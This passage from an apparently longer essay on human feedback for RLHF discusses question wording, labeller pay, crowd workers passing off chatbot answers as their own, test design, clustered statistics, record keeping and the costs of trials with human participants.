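The wording of a question also affects how people answer it. Kern and colleagues note that survey researchers have found that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements or "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts, which is a problem for preference data. Researchers could test this in RLHF by asking one random group which response is better and another which is worse, then training a separate reward model on each group's answers.

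Earlier items also affect how labellers score later ones, so each labeller should see the items in a different random order (see the section on fatigue). One labeller for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Researchers should also randomly swap the left and right options.

Asking people the same question repeatedly won't reveal these problems if the screen layout never changes. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) makes the same point about language models that label text. Repeating a prompt shows whether a model's labels are stable, but researchers have to try a different, equally reasonable prompt to see whether the labels depend on the prompt.

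### Pay

Paying for each comparison rewards speed. At 5 cents each, a labeller who takes 15 seconds earns $12 an hour, and one who takes 5 seconds earns $36. A fixed fee for the whole task has the same effect. In one survey described below, participants received $1.25 for about five minutes, or $15 an hour, but anyone who finished in two minutes earned $37.50 an hour. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, though researchers then have to watch for people who work very slowly.

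Bonuses for good work are an obvious alternative. Liu and colleagues, whose method of checking labellers with repeated queries appeared earlier, mathematically compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Under both schemes, the employer does worse than if it could observe quality perfectly. Checking four times as many answers cuts this loss to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about half with a threshold.

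The analysis assumes that labellers work more carefully when careful work pays better. Kaufmann and colleagues cite several studies in which performance bonuses did not improve labels, and others in which higher wages increased the amount of work but not its quality. None of these studies involved RLHF. For now, fairness and removing the incentive to rush are stronger reasons for decent hourly pay than the evidence that it improves labels.

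### Labellers who ask a chatbot

A labeller can also copy a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. The researchers then mistake AI feedback for human feedback. Estimates of how often this happens range from almost never to most of the time, partly because they measure different things.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025 and checked their written answers for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, although participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98% for past work. In a pilot study in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People copy text for other reasons too, so this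 figure is an upper limit on AI use.

The newest and most direct estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their submissions. The rate did not rise over the three years.

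A small group, 5% of workers, made 64% of the submissions that involved a chatbot. Based on the published percentages, even this group had a chatbot's help with only roughly 5% to 6% of their submissions.

For RLHF, the kinds of tasks affected are more worrying than the overall rate. About 53% of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and 55% involved subjective matters such as preferences. Labelling pairs of chatbot responses falls into both categories. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks. The 1% figure may be too low because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, and most of these workers also used other AI services. It may be too high for Prolific as a whole because every worker in the sample used ChatGPT regularly.

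Even a small share of chatbot labels can matter if the chatbot strongly favors one kind of answer. Suppose people are evenly split between short and long answers, but a chatbot picks the long one 90% of the time. If the chatbot supplies 1% of the labels, the share favoring long answers rises to 50.4%, which hardly matters. If it supplies 20%, that share rises to 58%.

The usual defences against workers using AI are weak. Chatbots pass ordinary attention checks and are often consistent enough to pass repeated queries. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI, so a high approval rate is little evidence that a worker doesn't use AI. Prolific's detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended answers.

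Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked. But even if 4% of people ignored such a request, there would be a 13% chance that a group of 50 included none of them. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced apparent AI use but also lowered data quality. When participants only compare responses, there is no typing to analyse, but researchers can still record when someone copies the responses or leaves the page, provided they tell participants.

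*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had noticed AI-written text. Of those 44, 57% excluded the affected answers, and 14% kept at least some of them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

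Fully automated participants seem to be rarer. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, cites a test of 5,200 participants on ten platforms in which at most 1% of participants on each platform except Mechanical Turk appeared to be AI agents. Prolific has an interest in that result, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the study's authors work there and that its Prolific participants had high approval ratings. The test could also miss capable agents, because agents the researchers ran scored as well as people on nearly every measure of quality.

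*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial with about 3,000 participants that should make it clearer whether pay drives AI use. It is due to run until the end of 2026.

### Designing a test

A good test needs more than good labels. As the second section explained, researchers can check whether a simulation ranks two methods correctly only by testing each method with both human and simulated feedback.

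Each participant should therefore train one agent with each method. The program can mix the two methods' queries, as Cheng and colleagues did with their backflip clips, so that participants don't know which agent they are teaching, and practice or tiredness affects both agents. Mixing also saves time, because a participant can answer queries for one agent while the other trains.

Experiments that compare methods should give each one the same amount of a participant's time instead of the same number of labels, since some questions take longer to answer than others. Each method might get 30 minutes, including time spent watching clips.

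A good comparison with simulated feedback needs three kinds of run, including a replay like the one suggested earlier for Metcalf and colleagues' experiment.

| Run | Who chooses the labels | Which clips |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The participant | Those the method selects during training |
| Replay | A program | The same clips that the participant saw |
| Simulation | A program | Those the method selects during a new run |

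Differences between the human run and the replay come from the labels, while differences between the replay and the simulation come from the clips. The program can label as an oracle in one replay and with realistic human errors in another, without using human time.

About one query in ten should be a repeat with the sides swapped. Twenty repeats are too few to judge one participant's consistency, since someone whose true consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%. But 34 participants give 680 repeats, enough for a useful estimate for the group. The direction of the changes also matters. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one labeller changed three repeated items to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so the total number of "annoying" labels hardly changed.

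At the end, the researchers should score both agents with the benchmark's reward and also ask people to compare them without knowing which is which. The people who gave training labels can judge whether the agents learned what they were trying to teach. People who gave no labels should judge the agents too, since they haven't spent an hour getting used to the agents' habits. If the benchmark favours one agent and both groups favour the other, the benchmark's reward probably leaves out something that people care about.

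### Eight people are not 800 observations

If eight people give 100 labels each, the researchers have 800 labels but not 800 independent opinions. A participant who dislikes a crouching gait will dislike it in every clip. Statisticians allow for this with the formula that gave the effective number of labellers in the section on fatigue. Here, the groups are each person's labels:

effective number of labels = total labels / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

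where m is the number of labels per person and ρ measures how much more alike one person's labels are than labels from different people. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1.

| People | Labels each | Total labels | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 73 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 79 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 276 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 421 |

Asking the same eight people for ten times as many labels barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 8/ρ, or 80. Spreading the original 800 labels over 80 people increases it far more.

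Suppose the eight people compare clips from two trained agents and choose agent A's clip in 55% of the 800 comparisons. If every label were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 58%, and A would appear to be better. Using the effective number of 73 labels, and also allowing for having only eight people, widens the interval to about 41% to 69%, so the data are compatible with a clear preference for either agent.

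The effect can be large in real data. Sehgal and colleagues calculated the confidence interval for their 1% estimate by resampling workers, which gave a range from 0.72% to 1.32%. If they had treated all 712,930 submissions as independent, the interval would have been about 13 times narrower. Their estimate is about as precise as one based on 4,200 independent submissions.

Kern and colleagues say their tests account for several labels from the same person, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with this. They report a t statistic of 5.93 for the gap between 29.6% and 28.2% in hate-speech labels, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. Treating every label as independent gives a t statistic of only about 2.1, and accounting for repeated labels from the same people would normally lower it. Their larger gaps, of four percentage points or more, are safer evidence.

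When each participant trains an agent with each of two methods, the simplest analysis uses the difference between the two agents' scores as that person's single data point. Training several agents on the same person's labels and averaging their scores reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it doesn't add participants. With eight participants and two equally good methods, one of them would win for all eight people by chance only 0.8% of the time, but for at least seven people about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

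The number of people a trial needs depends on how much the difference between the methods varies from person to person. If the average difference is as large as its standard deviation, ten participants give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the average is half the standard deviation, the trial needs about 34 participants for the same chance.

When a reward model is tested on held-out labels, it can score well by learning one person's labeling habits if that person's labels appear in both the training and the test data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided this by testing its model only on people whose labels were not used in training.

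### Records, data and tools

Many of the open questions about human feedback could be answered with records that labelling software can already keep.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for each labeller | Separating differences between people from inconsistency |
| Start and finish times | Measuring cost, practice and fatigue |
| Repeated queries | Measuring how often people contradict themselves |
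| Order of items and position of options | Detecting order effects and habits such as always choosing the left |
| Skips, ties and excluded answers | Checking whether the remaining labels are unusually easy |
| Version of the policy that produced each clip | Separating changes in the labeller from changes in the clips |
| Version of the instructions | Finding disagreements that a change of wording caused |

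Public data with all of these records would let researchers build simulated labellers from measured behaviour. Existing datasets contain only some of these records. Kern and colleagues published their labels with demographic information about the labellers, and Jafari and colleagues released their psychiatrists' ratings. But the first dataset covers tweets, the second has only three raters, and neither contains comparisons made while an agent was learning.

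Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences for language models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. One obstacle is that suppliers' standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data. Another is privacy, because exact times and a long series of opinions can identify a person. A public dataset should therefore give the time elapsed since the start of each session instead of dates.

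Researchers could report more about their feedback even when they can't share the data. Kaufmann and colleagues found that many don't report who gave the feedback. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections had no figures for agreement between labellers. A useful report would cover recruitment, pay, instructions, exclusions and agreement. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two labellers, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when people see different items.

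Researchers can use existing tools instead of building their own labelling screens. RLHF-Blender, an earlier project by Metz and others, has a configurable interface and stores several types of feedback in a common format. Kaufmann and colleagues welcomed it in 2023, but wanted examples, documentation and a connection to crowdsourcing services. Uni-RLHF combines a labelling platform with crowdsourced labels for standard control tasks. Research software often stops working as the simulators and web services around it change, so a team should complete a pilot with either tool before planning a trial around it.

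### What a trial costs

The main objection to human trials is the time they take, which rules them out for some purposes. Repeating every experiment in a typical paper with people would be impractical. The labelling for Muslimani and Taylor's simulated runs alone would have taken at least 180 hours if people had done it.

A trial that answers one well-chosen question is much cheaper. Suppose 34 people each spend 15 minutes on instructions and practice, 30 minutes labelling for each of two methods, and 15 minutes judging the results. At $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, their 51 hours would cost $714, plus the platform's fees. Discarding a quarter of the participants and replacing them would raise total pay to about $950.

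In studies with human participants, the researchers' time probably costs more than the participants' time. Researchers have to write and test instructions, obtain ethical approval, and run a server that can train agents while people wait. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that such studies are rare partly because researchers have little experience running them, and propose shared software to connect RLHF experiments with crowdsourcing platforms. Laboratories could also split the work by testing their methods in one joint trial, which would give each more participants than it could afford alone.

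Testing in stages keeps most of the savings from simulation. Researchers can first compare many methods and settings using an oracle and several kinds of faulty labeller, and drop the methods that fail even with good labels. They can then run a pilot with about five people to find confusing instructions and clips that look identical. Finally, they can test the two or three best methods in a trial on one or two tasks, with the number of participants and the exclusion rules fixed in advance.

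Researchers who screen methods in simulation might spend too long on one that works only there, or too quickly drop one that works with human feedback but not with simulated feedback. They can partly guard against dropping a method too early by including one simple, well-known method in every human trial, whatever its simulated score.

Not every paper needs all three stages. Simulation can fully test whether an algorithm recovers a known reward function from fewer correct labels. Researchers who want to claim that the algorithm saves people time or copes with human error should run the human trial before they publish that claim. If the trial contradicts the simulation, the recorded labels and times will help them find out what the simulated labeller got wrong.
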